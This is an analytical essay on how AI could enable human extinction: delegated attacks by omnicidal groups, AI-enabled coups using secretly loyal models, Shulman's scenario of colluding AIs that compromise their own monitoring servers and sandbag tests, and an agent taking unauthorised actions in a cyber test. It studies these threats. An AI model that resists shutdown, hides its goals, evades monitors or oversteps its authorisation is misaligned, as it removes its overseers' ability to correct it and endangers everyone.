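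- It is easier to prevent. Governments already have police, laws and access controls for stopping dangerous people, whereas nobody has solved the technical problem of keeping harmful aims out of an AI.
- It is easier to detect. The human and the AI have to exchange instructions and results, and other people might notice the messages or the purchases that follow from them. A misaligned AI can plan without telling anyone.
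- It is harder to expand. One person can direct only so many AIs, while AIs that plan for themselves don't have to wait for instructions.

The limit on human attention would matter most in a search for survivors. In Rodriguez's example, 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000. Suppose the attacker can make 100 good decisions a day and each search needs five a day. The attacker could run 20 searches at a time. If each took a month, reaching all 800 groups would take more than three years, even if no search failed. AIs that planned for themselves could look for all 800 groups in the first month, given enough machines. The slower, human-run campaign would give some groups years of warning.

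An attacker strong enough to subdue everyone could also kill everyone, and might do so to prevent a rebellion. This is a better answer to the objection that humanity would recover from such an attack than the common one, which is that the damage could be permanent even if many people lived, because everyone except the ruler would still have no control over their future. The common answer is true, but an outcome with many survivors would be an existential catastrophe, not extinction.

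However, this attacker would have to outlive everybody else. If they died early, of old age or from their own weapon, the AI would have no more plans to carry out. So a human planner with a skilled AI could cause a terrible disaster, perhaps years before AIs could run one alone, but would still lack much of the persistence needed to cause extinction.

### Asking for an outcome instead of a weapon

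Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task) to design a devastating virus and help release it. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power such an AI confers, regardless of who uses it, so the cultist is a concern even for people who find a rebellious AI implausible.

Nielsen asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one yet. A superintelligence might quickly find one that human scientists would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. It might also give apocalyptic groups the competence most of them have lacked.

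The survivor argument depends on the difference between killing 90% of people and killing everyone. Nielsen treats the two together because war and failing infrastructure would gravely threaten anyone who survived a 90% death rate. In this scenario, the cultist has asked only for a weapon, so the AI has done what it was told once the virus is out, and finding any survivors is up to the cultist. If the cultist instead asked for a world without people, the AI would have to check who was still alive and try again.

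Kallenborn and Ackerman come closer to the second request. They suggest that a superintelligence "controlled or inspired by terrorists" could take over society, exterminate people or extract resources until the Earth was unliveable. The word "inspired" covers an AI that took up the terrorists' aim without remaining under their control.

In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an early autonomous agent that ran on OpenAI's technology, to destroy humanity. It searched the web, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between how much freedom to act a system has and how reliably it uses that freedom. ChaosGPT was very unreliable, though it had a lot of freedom.

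A reliable system would remove the two main limits on a human planner. Nobody would have to approve each search, and the campaign could continue after the attacker's death. Nielsen mentions a precedent, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which was meant to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders, though it had no way to find survivors. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future war in which automated drone fleets keep fighting as the people in each country die out.

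Without an AI, a campaign lasting 200 years would need about eight rulers in a row who all wanted everyone dead. An AI could replace all of them. It could also carry on even if the attacker lost their nerve after seeing the first few billion deaths.

Delegation also lets omnicidal attackers use the industrial expansion behind most of Greenblatt's extinction estimate, which they could hardly do otherwise. They could tell an AI to make the Earth uninhabitable, accepting that they would die with everyone else. Greenblatt expects many AIs to care slightly about people, but that concern would offer little protection, because an AI obeying this order would already be overriding it.

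Delegation would be much riskier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo or RISE, which wanted a chosen few to survive. They would have to trust the AI to recognise those people and their descendants for decades, and nobody could correct it if it made a mistake.

### What the attacker would still need

Once the attacker was dead, nobody would be there to notice if the AI broke down or drifted from its aim. If there is a 1% chance each week that one of these failures happens and ends the campaign, the AI has only about a 7% chance of still running it after five years. If the weekly chance is 0.1%, the AI has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only about a 35% chance of lasting 20.

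Several copies of the AI could check one another. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of failing in any week, and the other two always repair a copy that fails alone, the campaign ends only if at least two fail in the same week. The chance of that is about 0.03% in any given week, so the campaign has a 93% chance of lasting five years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for broken hardware, but three copies of the same AI would probably misread an instruction in the same way.

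An attacker who delegated would therefore have their own alignment problem. They would need an AI that understood the order as they meant it and kept following it through years of reflection and changing circumstances. If they got this wrong, the AI might stop too early, find a reason to spare people, or pursue some other goal. In the last case, it would be an ordinary misaligned AI that someone had started with bad intentions.

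Obedience also creates a weakness. If the AI does what its users tell it, survivors or soldiers who reach its controls might tell it to stop. The attacker could prevent this by making it ignore everyone else, but then they would have to get the order right the first time, and they might be unable to call off the attack if they changed their mind.

The AI would have to maintain itself too, so it couldn't safely strike until machines could run the economy without people. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about how soon that might be. But an attacker who delegated could be patient and tell the AI to wait until robots ran enough of the economy, even if that happened after the attacker's death. Meanwhile, the AI would have to stay hidden and keep running in a working society, where other people's AIs would be improving too.

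Finally, the AI would need physical means of reaching people, and a small group has very little to give it. The AI would have to gain control of factories, vehicles and weapons by earning money, stealing or persuading people, while governments could still stop it. An AI that could do this starting with so little would be about as capable as one that could take over the world for its own reasons. This suggests that a small group could not delegate an extinction campaign until misaligned AI was already a serious danger. An attacker who started with a government's resources could use a less capable AI.

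The attacker also has to get hold of the AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that terrorists would struggle to acquire a superintelligence if creating one took an enormous data centre, and would have a much better chance if it took only a laptop with an internet connection. Even if it did take a data centre, a single radicalised computer scientist with access might be able to acquire one. Safety standards would help little, because terrorists would ignore them.

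In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk at zero because no superintelligence existed. They expected the risk to jump as soon as someone created one and then grow as knowledge of how to build one spread, though they also expected governments and companies to act to reduce it. Their estimate covers only superintelligence. An AI might be able to run part of a campaign before it was better than people at everything, so the abilities of today's agents also matter.

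### How much AI agents can do alone

No published test measures an AI's ability to keep up a campaign for years. The closest measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. An agent with a one-week horizon might finish a one-week task in an afternoon, or run for a month and fail, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI runs.

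These horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early 2026 it was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were few long tasks to test the model on.

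METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

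Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, or eight doublings of a 40-hour week. At the current rate, eight doublings would take less than two and a half years. If the trend continued and applied to this kind of work, an AI could have a 50% chance of completing a five-year project by 2029.

The 2029 date depends little on the estimate of today's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would move the date by about four months.

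It is harder to say whether the trend will continue. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. But difficulty rises fairly steadily for tasks longer than half an hour, so this gives little reason to dismiss the more recent growth.

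A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. The extrapolation gives leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's data imply (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as Google's data imply (about 9 minutes). Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and some of Naam's critics suggest that the company is far ahead.

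An attack on people in hiding would be much messier than a software test, so Naam's figures may be the better guide. If the true horizon for such work is 12 minutes, it would have to double between 15 and 16 times to reach 10,000 hours. Even at METR's rate, that would take more than four and a half years, and Naam finds that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly.

The models also showed weak judgement in the new tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that companies train AI largely on problems such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to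 confirm.

A search for the last survivors would be work of this kind. If an AI heard nothing from a valley, it might not learn for years whether everyone there was dead or hiding. In one scenario that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, groups that want to kill everyone get the missing practice by training themselves and their AIs inside detailed simulations of the world until they have solved every problem with their plan. But nobody has data on how the last few thousand people alive would behave. A simulation could model power grids accurately and still be wrong about the survivors, and the attackers wouldn't find out until the real attack.

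For now, AI agents seem better suited to working with a human planner than to full delegation, because their judgement lags behind their skill. Finishing a week's work already takes a good deal of planning, so they aren't quite the aimless tool of the modified paperclip story. But the tests are all run with working electricity, and they don't measure whether an AI would keep to a murderous aim, repair its own power supply or operate after a collapse.

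### Misuse or misalignment?

If someone delegated an attack to an AI, the obvious label would be misuse, because the AI would be doing what its user wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping misuse and misalignment separate. A misused AI may follow a harmful instruction perfectly, so making it better at following instructions doesn't help. Safeguards also have to control who can use the AI and for what.

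Sienicki and Sienicki set out what each danger depends on:

risk from autonomous misalignment = f(capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment, weakness of safeguards)

risk from misuse = f(capability, access, harmful human purpose, weakness of safeguards)

In both lines, f means "depends on", and none of the factors has a numerical value. Access means the AI's channels for affecting the world, persistence means its continued activity over time, and strategic competence means its ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them. The list for misuse is shorter because an AI can help a harmful person without acting much on its own.

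A delegated attack needs nearly everything on the longer list, but with a harmful human purpose in place of misalignment. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this, noting that misuse may involve autonomous systems and that a factor left out of a formula can still be relevant. They also point out that an AI can persist without any desire to preserve itself, for example because someone designed it to keep running.

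To everyone except the attacker, though, the AI would behave like a misaligned one. It would gather resources, hide its plans and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't carry out the order if it were off. Once the attacker was dead, there would be no user left to arrest or bargain with. The AI might even count as misaligned by definition, since misalignment means pursuing aims that developers and users did not intend, and the developer presumably didn't intend the killing even though the user did.

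Critch and Tsimerman classify cases by who, if anyone, intended to kill, instead of using the two labels. They call the killing of all or almost all humans "omnicide" and divide it into five categories. In one, nobody means to kill anyone, and people die as a side effect of industrial progress. In the other four, the one who intends the killing is a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or an AI. A case that fits more than one category goes in the first one listed, and AI is listed last. They also say the AI category involves no human intention to commit omnicide.

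Under these rules, a delegated attack by a small group belongs under individuals, even if the group dies on the first day and the AI spends the next century hunting survivors. This makes sense for assigning blame. But the category says very little about how the attack would unfold, as a comparison of the three kinds of attack shows:

| | Human planner with a skilled AI | Delegated attack | Misaligned AI |
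|---|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | A human | A human | The AI's training, by accident |
| Who plans the follow-up | A human | The AI | The AI |
| What happens if the human attacker dies | The follow-up stops | The follow-up continues | There is no human attacker |
| Whose intention counts | The human's | The human's | The AI's, if it means to kill |

A human starts a delegated attack, as in an attack planned by a human, but an AI follows it up, as in an attack by a misaligned AI. Checking whether the AI is obeying its user doesn't help much in telling a delegated attack from a misaligned AI's. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for the AI category, a social media AI gets hold of a more capable system and asks it to take over the internet. The second AI is obeying its user, which is another AI.

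It therefore makes sense to treat a delegated attack as misuse when estimating the chance of an attempt, and as misalignment when estimating the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of an attempt depends on how many people want everyone dead and whether they can get a suitable AI to obey them. Once the AI has started, the outcome depends on what it can do and who opposes it, and hardly at all on whether its aim came from a human or from misalignment.

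Delegation also removes much of what makes human attackers easier to catch. While a human is planning the attack, the police may have months or years to notice the exchanges with the AI. If the human gives only one order, there may be just one conversation to notice. After that, the best chance of stopping the attack is to spot what the AI is buying, building or breaking into.

A government could also create an AI that hunts people down without wanting many people dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a state that responds to a major terrorist attack by hurriedly removing a superintelligence's safeguards and sending it after the group responsible. If the AI went on to kill almost everyone, Critch and Tsimerman would count this as intentional killing by a state, because they include cases where someone meant to kill only a few people, though the government would surely call it misalignment.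 In either case, the government would have given the AI its initial orders to find people who were hiding, and the means to do so.

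## A ruler with an automated army

Governments already have the factories, vehicles and weapons that a small group would have to build or steal, but they can use them only while enough people cooperate. A ruler who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this limit if it surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. With such AI, a few people or even one might seize a country, including an established democracy. They expect the threat to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

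### Power without cooperation

Davidson and colleagues describe three changes that would make a coup easier:

- Machines could replace people who might disobey. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. If AIs and robots did this work and obeyed one leader, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. The leader could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.
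- The machines' loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AIs to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could do the same for its successors until some of them were running weapons. Researchers have already built AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. The head of a leading project might have millions of superhuman AIs to plan a coup, develop weapons or take over robots that the army already owned.

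In one fictional example, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence. Reeves replaces the researchers with AIs that answer only to him, then has those AIs make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing wrong, and the army adopts drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

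A coup may need only a small part of the army. A few battalions were enough for some past coups because they could stop other forces from intervening. Killing everyone would take far more machines, since a robot force just large enough to hold a capital city couldn't search the world's mountains and islands.

A ruler could also have an army of robots long before the economy could run without people. Human workers might still mine the metal and make the chips for the robots. The ruler could then ignore what people wanted but would still need their labour, and killing most of them would soon disable the army. A ruler who wanted to kill everyone else would therefore have to wait for the same self-sufficient economy as a misaligned AI, so Cotra and Lee's disagreement about when AI could manage without people matters here too.

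### Conquest, war and neglect

The ruler would also have to control more than one country. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, then use that country's lead against the others. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin (2024) is more doubtful about world conquest. The report, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, describes disasters that people might cause with AI. Martin scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility, assuming a world in which misuse is the main concern, and for severity, where 10 means a certain existential catastrophe. The scores are intuitive first guesses.

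| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China gains a huge lead in AI, becomes totalitarian and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and uses it to set up a world government | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people with no economic role and no leverage over a rich elite | 6 | 4 |
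| The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight with weapons worse than today's nuclear arsenals | 4 | 9 |

Martin thinks the least plausible step in "2084" is the decision to conquer the whole world and the success of the attempt. The conqueror would have to be confident of winning a nuclear war, which might require a military lead equivalent to a century or more of progress. An AI-enabled coup in the leading country would make conquest simpler, but whoever carried it out would still face other countries with nuclear weapons.

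The war scores highest for severity even though neither side wants extinction. AI commanders fight faster than people can follow, nobody can recall the forces, and both sides use weapons that serve no strategic purpose. The few survivors struggle to find food, but nobody hunts them down, so any extinction would come from the damage already done. Martin considers war the biggest danger overall. On these scores, automated armies are more likely to destroy humanity by fighting each other than by obeying one victorious ruler.

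The victorious rulers score lower because they would probably keep people alive. In "Let Them Eat Cake", machines do the policing as well as the work, and some governments use swarms of armed drones against protesters. Some of the rich come to see everyone else as a drain on resources. But Martin notes that these elites have no ideology that calls for repression, and that even a little redistribution in such a rich economy would prevent poverty.

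### What the ruler would want

A ruler who controlled the world through machines could meet most of the conditions for killing everyone. The economy would keep running as people died, the army could search for survivors and reach them, and there might be no rival left to intervene. It is much more doubtful that the ruler would want to kill everyone. Martin sees little reason to assume that any human attacker would have that aim, and expects a company that seized the world to value its own survival and humanity's.

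*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, where Davidson works, leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. One worry is that people willing to seize the world would tend to be unusually callous and self-obsessed. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely of an AI. But most rulers want subjects, and a sadist needs living victims, so this is mainly a reason to expect more suffering and only a weak reason to expect extinction. The note also suggests that a secure ruler might behave better, because people often do terrible things to gain or keep power.

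Commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether rulers would keep people alive. One wrote that almost no competent human wants extinction. Another replied that we can't know, because nobody has ever had the power to bring it about. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, this commenter wrote, but a Hitler who could replace anyone on Earth with an AI might have killed more than 95% of humanity. A commenter on *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* made a similar point, that people have never gained total control of humanity because they lacked the ability, so we can't infer from the past what they would do with that control.

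The first commenter answered that we do know something about human desires. Once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether it's unconditional love or having everybody cower in fear, and dead people can't provide either. The reply was that AIs could provide both, since someone could make one that was funnier, braver and more attractive than any human companion. The first commenter guessed that most rulers would still prefer people.

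Even if a ruler preferred AI companions, that would remove only one reason for keeping people alive. It wouldn't give the ruler a reason to send machines to kill the people in a fishing village. The danger from such a ruler is more like the danger from an AI's industrial expansion, except that the ruler would need to keep some place habitable.

Greed isn't much of a reason to kill everyone either. One commenter pointed out that people go on wanting more no matter how rich they are, and suggested a common model in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. In this model, though, giving up a small fraction of a fortune barely reduces a person's satisfaction. If sparing humanity took a billionth of the resources within reach, as Greenblatt estimates for an AI, even a very greedy ruler would do it if they cared about people slightly. It would take a larger share of the resources of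 a ruler who never expanded beyond Earth, where people take up land that the ruler might want.

Other rulers might want a particular people dead, or not care about foreigners. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* feared that if one country controlled an obedient AI powerful enough to take over the world, everyone outside that country might eventually die. The commenter pointed to how little people do for those in starving or war-torn countries. But rich countries that neglect famines don't send troops to kill the survivors, so this is better evidence that a ruler would abandon foreigners than that a ruler would set out to kill them.

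Fear is a stronger motive, because people abroad might build a rival AI. A ruler could prevent this by disarming other countries, or by taking away their advanced technology and leaving their people to live as peasants. This would be brutal, but it wouldn't require killing everyone. A ruler with no equal opponent would be able to watch the remaining people, much as superintelligent guards could in the reply to Soares.

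That leaves rulers who would kill everyone outside their own circle. They might do it to rule out rebellion, to have the planet to themselves or to protect nature, as RISE intended. A short forum post introducing the essay *Populectomy* explains why this might become more common. Mass killing has always needed many willing helpers who don't want to be killed themselves, so cooperating with rivals has usually been better than eliminating them. According to the post, mass civilisation will end once people no longer need human allies to eliminate their rivals.

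The post is right that rulers' need for helpers has protected people. Losing that need would remove one obstacle for a ruler who already wanted billions dead, but it would give other rulers no new reason to kill them, and the post's conclusion depends on such a reason. If several people controlled the automated economy, rather than one, they would probably compete, and some might object to the slaughter or fear that they were next.

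### What genocides show about pursuit

Genocides are the closest historical precedent for hunting down a scattered population. Nazi Germany and its collaborators killed about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of those in Europe, and kept hunting for people in hiding even as Germany was losing the war. In Rwanda in 1994, attackers with mostly simple weapons killed perhaps three-quarters of the country's Tutsi in about 100 days. People can be willing to keep searching for hidden families even when it does nothing to help them win a war.

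Yet both campaigns left many survivors, although the killers controlled most of the territory throughout the killing. Bringing humanity below 5,000 would take seven rounds of killing 90% of the people remaining. Killing two-thirds of a population amounts to only about half of one such round, and killing three-quarters to about 60% of one.

Many survivors escaped to places the killers didn't control or hid among people who weren't being hunted. In October 1943, more than 7,000 of Denmark's Jews crossed by boat to neutral Sweden with the help of other Danes. Opposing armies ended both genocides. If someone ruled the whole world, there would be no neutral country to escape to and no opposing army, so survival rates from past genocides may overestimate how many people would survive.

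It's harder to say how well machines would search. Past killers relied on official registers, identity papers and neighbours who informed on people. Machines could watch much larger areas, and they wouldn't get tired or take bribes. Killing everyone outside a small circle would also be simpler in one way, because the machines wouldn't have to tell victims from bystanders. Any campfire would mark a target, and fugitives would have no one to shelter them who wasn't also a target. But people outside the circle would have no reason to inform on their neighbours once they understood that they would die too.

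Genocides are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would want to kill everybody. The perpetrators set out to destroy a particular group and meant their own people to live, often on the land and property of the dead. Their persistence is evidence of how a ruler might treat a hated minority, but a ruler would need a very different goal to kill the whole species, including their own family and supporters.

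### The circle that survives

If a ruler killed everyone outside a circle of people, those inside it would still be alive. They would be far better off than the survivors Rodriguez considered, because machines could grow their food and repair their homes. A failed harvest would be much less dangerous, and a circle of about 1,000 people could have enough genetic diversity to last.

The circle could still die out later. It would depend on machines that its members might not understand, and nobody else would be left to help if something went wrong. Its members might also murder one another. If a circle of 1,000 had a 1% chance of dying out each year, it would have an 87% chance of dying out within 200 years. The circle might reduce this risk by having more children or settling in several places.

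The circle's survival would make little difference to almost everyone else. If a ruler left 10,000 people alive out of 8 billion, an average person's chance of being among them would be 1 in 800,000. An AI that does what its owners want could therefore be as lethal to that person as a misaligned one. This changes the usual bargain, in which people accept some risk that AI will go wrong because everyone would share the benefits if it went right. If AI could kill them and their children even when it worked as its owners intended, that danger would add to the danger of misalignment, and slowing AI down would reduce both.

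An obedient AI would kill billions of people only if its owners told it to, and the more likely kinds of ruler would prefer subjects or disarmed neighbours. The argument is right about what such a killing would mean for its victims, but it would go too far to conclude that AI is bound to kill the average person whether or not it is misaligned.

Another objection is that the survivors in the circle could have descendants and rebuild a civilisation, perhaps one with a good deal of happiness, while an AI that killed everyone would leave no people at all. This difference will matter little to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today, but it could matter enormously to someone who cares about everyone who might ever live. The *Populectomy* post doesn't rank the two outcomes, because it presents both as reasons to resist AI.

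It is also unclear whether a ruler could have this power without a serious danger of misalignment. By the time AI can kill nearly everyone for its owners, it may be able to do so for its own reasons. Human rulers make up a larger share of the danger if alignment turns out to be easy, but if it is hard, even well-meaning rulers won't be enough to protect anyone.

The danger of misalignment might be greatest during a coup. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* noted that the leader would have to trust AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use people to check on them, because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could keep power for itself, or let the leader think he was in charge while he was useful. In the second case, the leader's wish to keep his subjects alive would protect them only until the AI no longer needed him.

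### Permanent rule without extinction

A ruler could cause an existential catastrophe without mass killing. Ord's definition includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which a tyranny could bring about if it never ended. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, followers deserted or foreign armies invaded. An automated army can't desert the way human soldiers can, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Martin adds that AI could help a regime find dissidents, and that future medicine might greatly extend its leaders' lives.

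Martin still expects some dissent to survive and rates even the conquest in "2084" only 6 out of 10 for severity. But Martin also thinks a stable tyranny could cause enough suffering to be worse than extinction.

Two commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether the difference between permanent rule and extinction matters. One thought that people living on with almost no power compared with their ruler might be ethically little different from everyone dying. The other thought the outcomes were extremely different, because living people might one day get a better world. The second view is more convincing as long as there is some chance of change. If the ruler could make the tyranny permanent, the main difference would be whatever value people's lives still had under it.

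How bad a human takeover would be can affect whether it's worth preventing. Davidson and colleagues say there is a strong case for working to prevent coups even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful AI. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, a human takeover that removed the risk of an AI takeover would be preferable whenever that risk was above 10%. Davidson replied that measures against coups wouldn't usually make an AI takeover more likely. Some of them, such as checking AIs for secret loyalties, should help against both.

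An estimate of extinction risk leaves out most of the existential risk from such takeovers. Suppose there is a 4% chance that someone uses AI to take over the world this century. If that happens, suppose there is a 50% chance that the takeover permanently destroys humanity's potential, including a 2% chance that it kills everyone. Takeovers would then add 2 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe but only 0.08 points to the risk of extinction.

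If a ruler killed everyone outside a small circle, the outcome would be harder to classify. With 3,000 survivors, humanity would not be extinct in the ordinary sense. But 3,000 is below the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold, so its forecasters would have had to count this case as extinction, even if the survivors were healthy, well supplied and raising children.

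## Defenders and survivors who have AI too

Almost any attacker would face governments, companies and hospitals with AI of their own. The exception is a ruler who had already conquered the world and had no rivals left. An attacker can take its time, make mistakes and try again if it has no equal opponent, but otherwise it may never get a second try. Much therefore depends on whether the defenders' AI still works for them.

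### Subverted AI and ordinary misuse

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, described the worst case for defenders in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Some safety plans rely on one AI to police another, but in Shulman's scenario all the AIs want to take power and act together, so none of them stops the rest. They begin by breaking into the servers they run on, because the software that trains and monitors them runs there too. People continue to get good reports and build chips, robots and automated weapons, until their army disobeys an order.

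Patel asked whether AI might help countries form alliances or check one another's intentions. Shulman said it could in several ways, but not in this scenario, because "all the AIs in the world have been subverted".

When someone misuses AI, other people usually still control most of it. 80,000 Hours suggests that defenders could use AI to screen DNA orders before companies fill them, watch for suspicious purchases and laboratory work, and detect cyberattacks as they happen.

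Defenders' access to AI could make misuse less of an extinction threat than misalignment, even if both involved the same model. Suppose a small group runs 1,000 copies of it, while governments and companies run 10 million. If the defenders used 1% of their copies to stop the group, those copies would outnumber the group's a hundred to one. In Shulman's misalignment scenario, all 10 million copies would work against people, who would have none on their side.

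The contrast is weaker in some cases, because misaligned AIs might fail to cooperate. Shulman discusses some that would rather strike early than be replaced by newer models. They would have to act while people still controlled the servers and before anyone had built a robot army. Shulman suggests that they might hold off a response by threatening to release a biological weapon, or win allies by offering advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind. But an AI that had to bargain like this would not yet have met the fifth condition. Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five, partly because AIs planning one would have to keep performing well whenever people tested them.

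Some people could also subvert the AI that others depend on. Davidson and colleagues describe the head of an AI company whose models are secretly loyal to him. If governments and armies used those models, he would be in much the same position as Shulman's AIs. Patel mentioned a precedent from ordinary software. Ken Thompson, who helped create the operating system Unix, showed that one programmer could hide a way into systems that many other people trusted. The fifth condition therefore depends on whether the attacker controls the defenders' AI. Most human attackers would not control it, but a few of the people who build AI might.

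Even if their AIs aren't conspiring, defenders can't assume they are reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and that people may struggle to check this oversight. An agent overstepping in a test is far less serious than a worldwide conspiracy, but defenders with 10 million copies of an AI may have fewer dependable ones than they think.

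### A head start of a few months

The AIs in Shulman's scenario would include the best in the world. A human attacker outside the leading companies and governments would more likely use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first did as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The companies that make closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

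The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested slightly older models, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Attackers without a data centre are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were up to a year behind the best AI.

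A lead of a few months gives defenders only a small advantage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Defenders' larger numbers would probably help them more than this difference in skill.

Some developers also remove dangerous knowledge before releasing a model. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and the simulated tasks it practised on, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

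The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model gained about 48 percentage points and would have gained about 57 without the cuts, so Moonshot removed roughly a sixth of the improvement. The company said it aimed only to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could get some of the missing skill by downloading that model instead.

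Researchers have tried the same approach in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without certain hazardous material lacked that knowledge but could still use it if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open models that work with proteins was effective and selective, but that further training might undo it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether an open model gives an attacker anything that published data and search tools don't.

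Other developers have given defenders more time by delaying release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the risk of cyberattacks. But a delay can only give defenders a head start, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, monitor how they use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to get ready for what attackers will soon be able to do.

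Defenders often aren't ready in time, sometimes even after they have found a flaw and written the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open model for hacking, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

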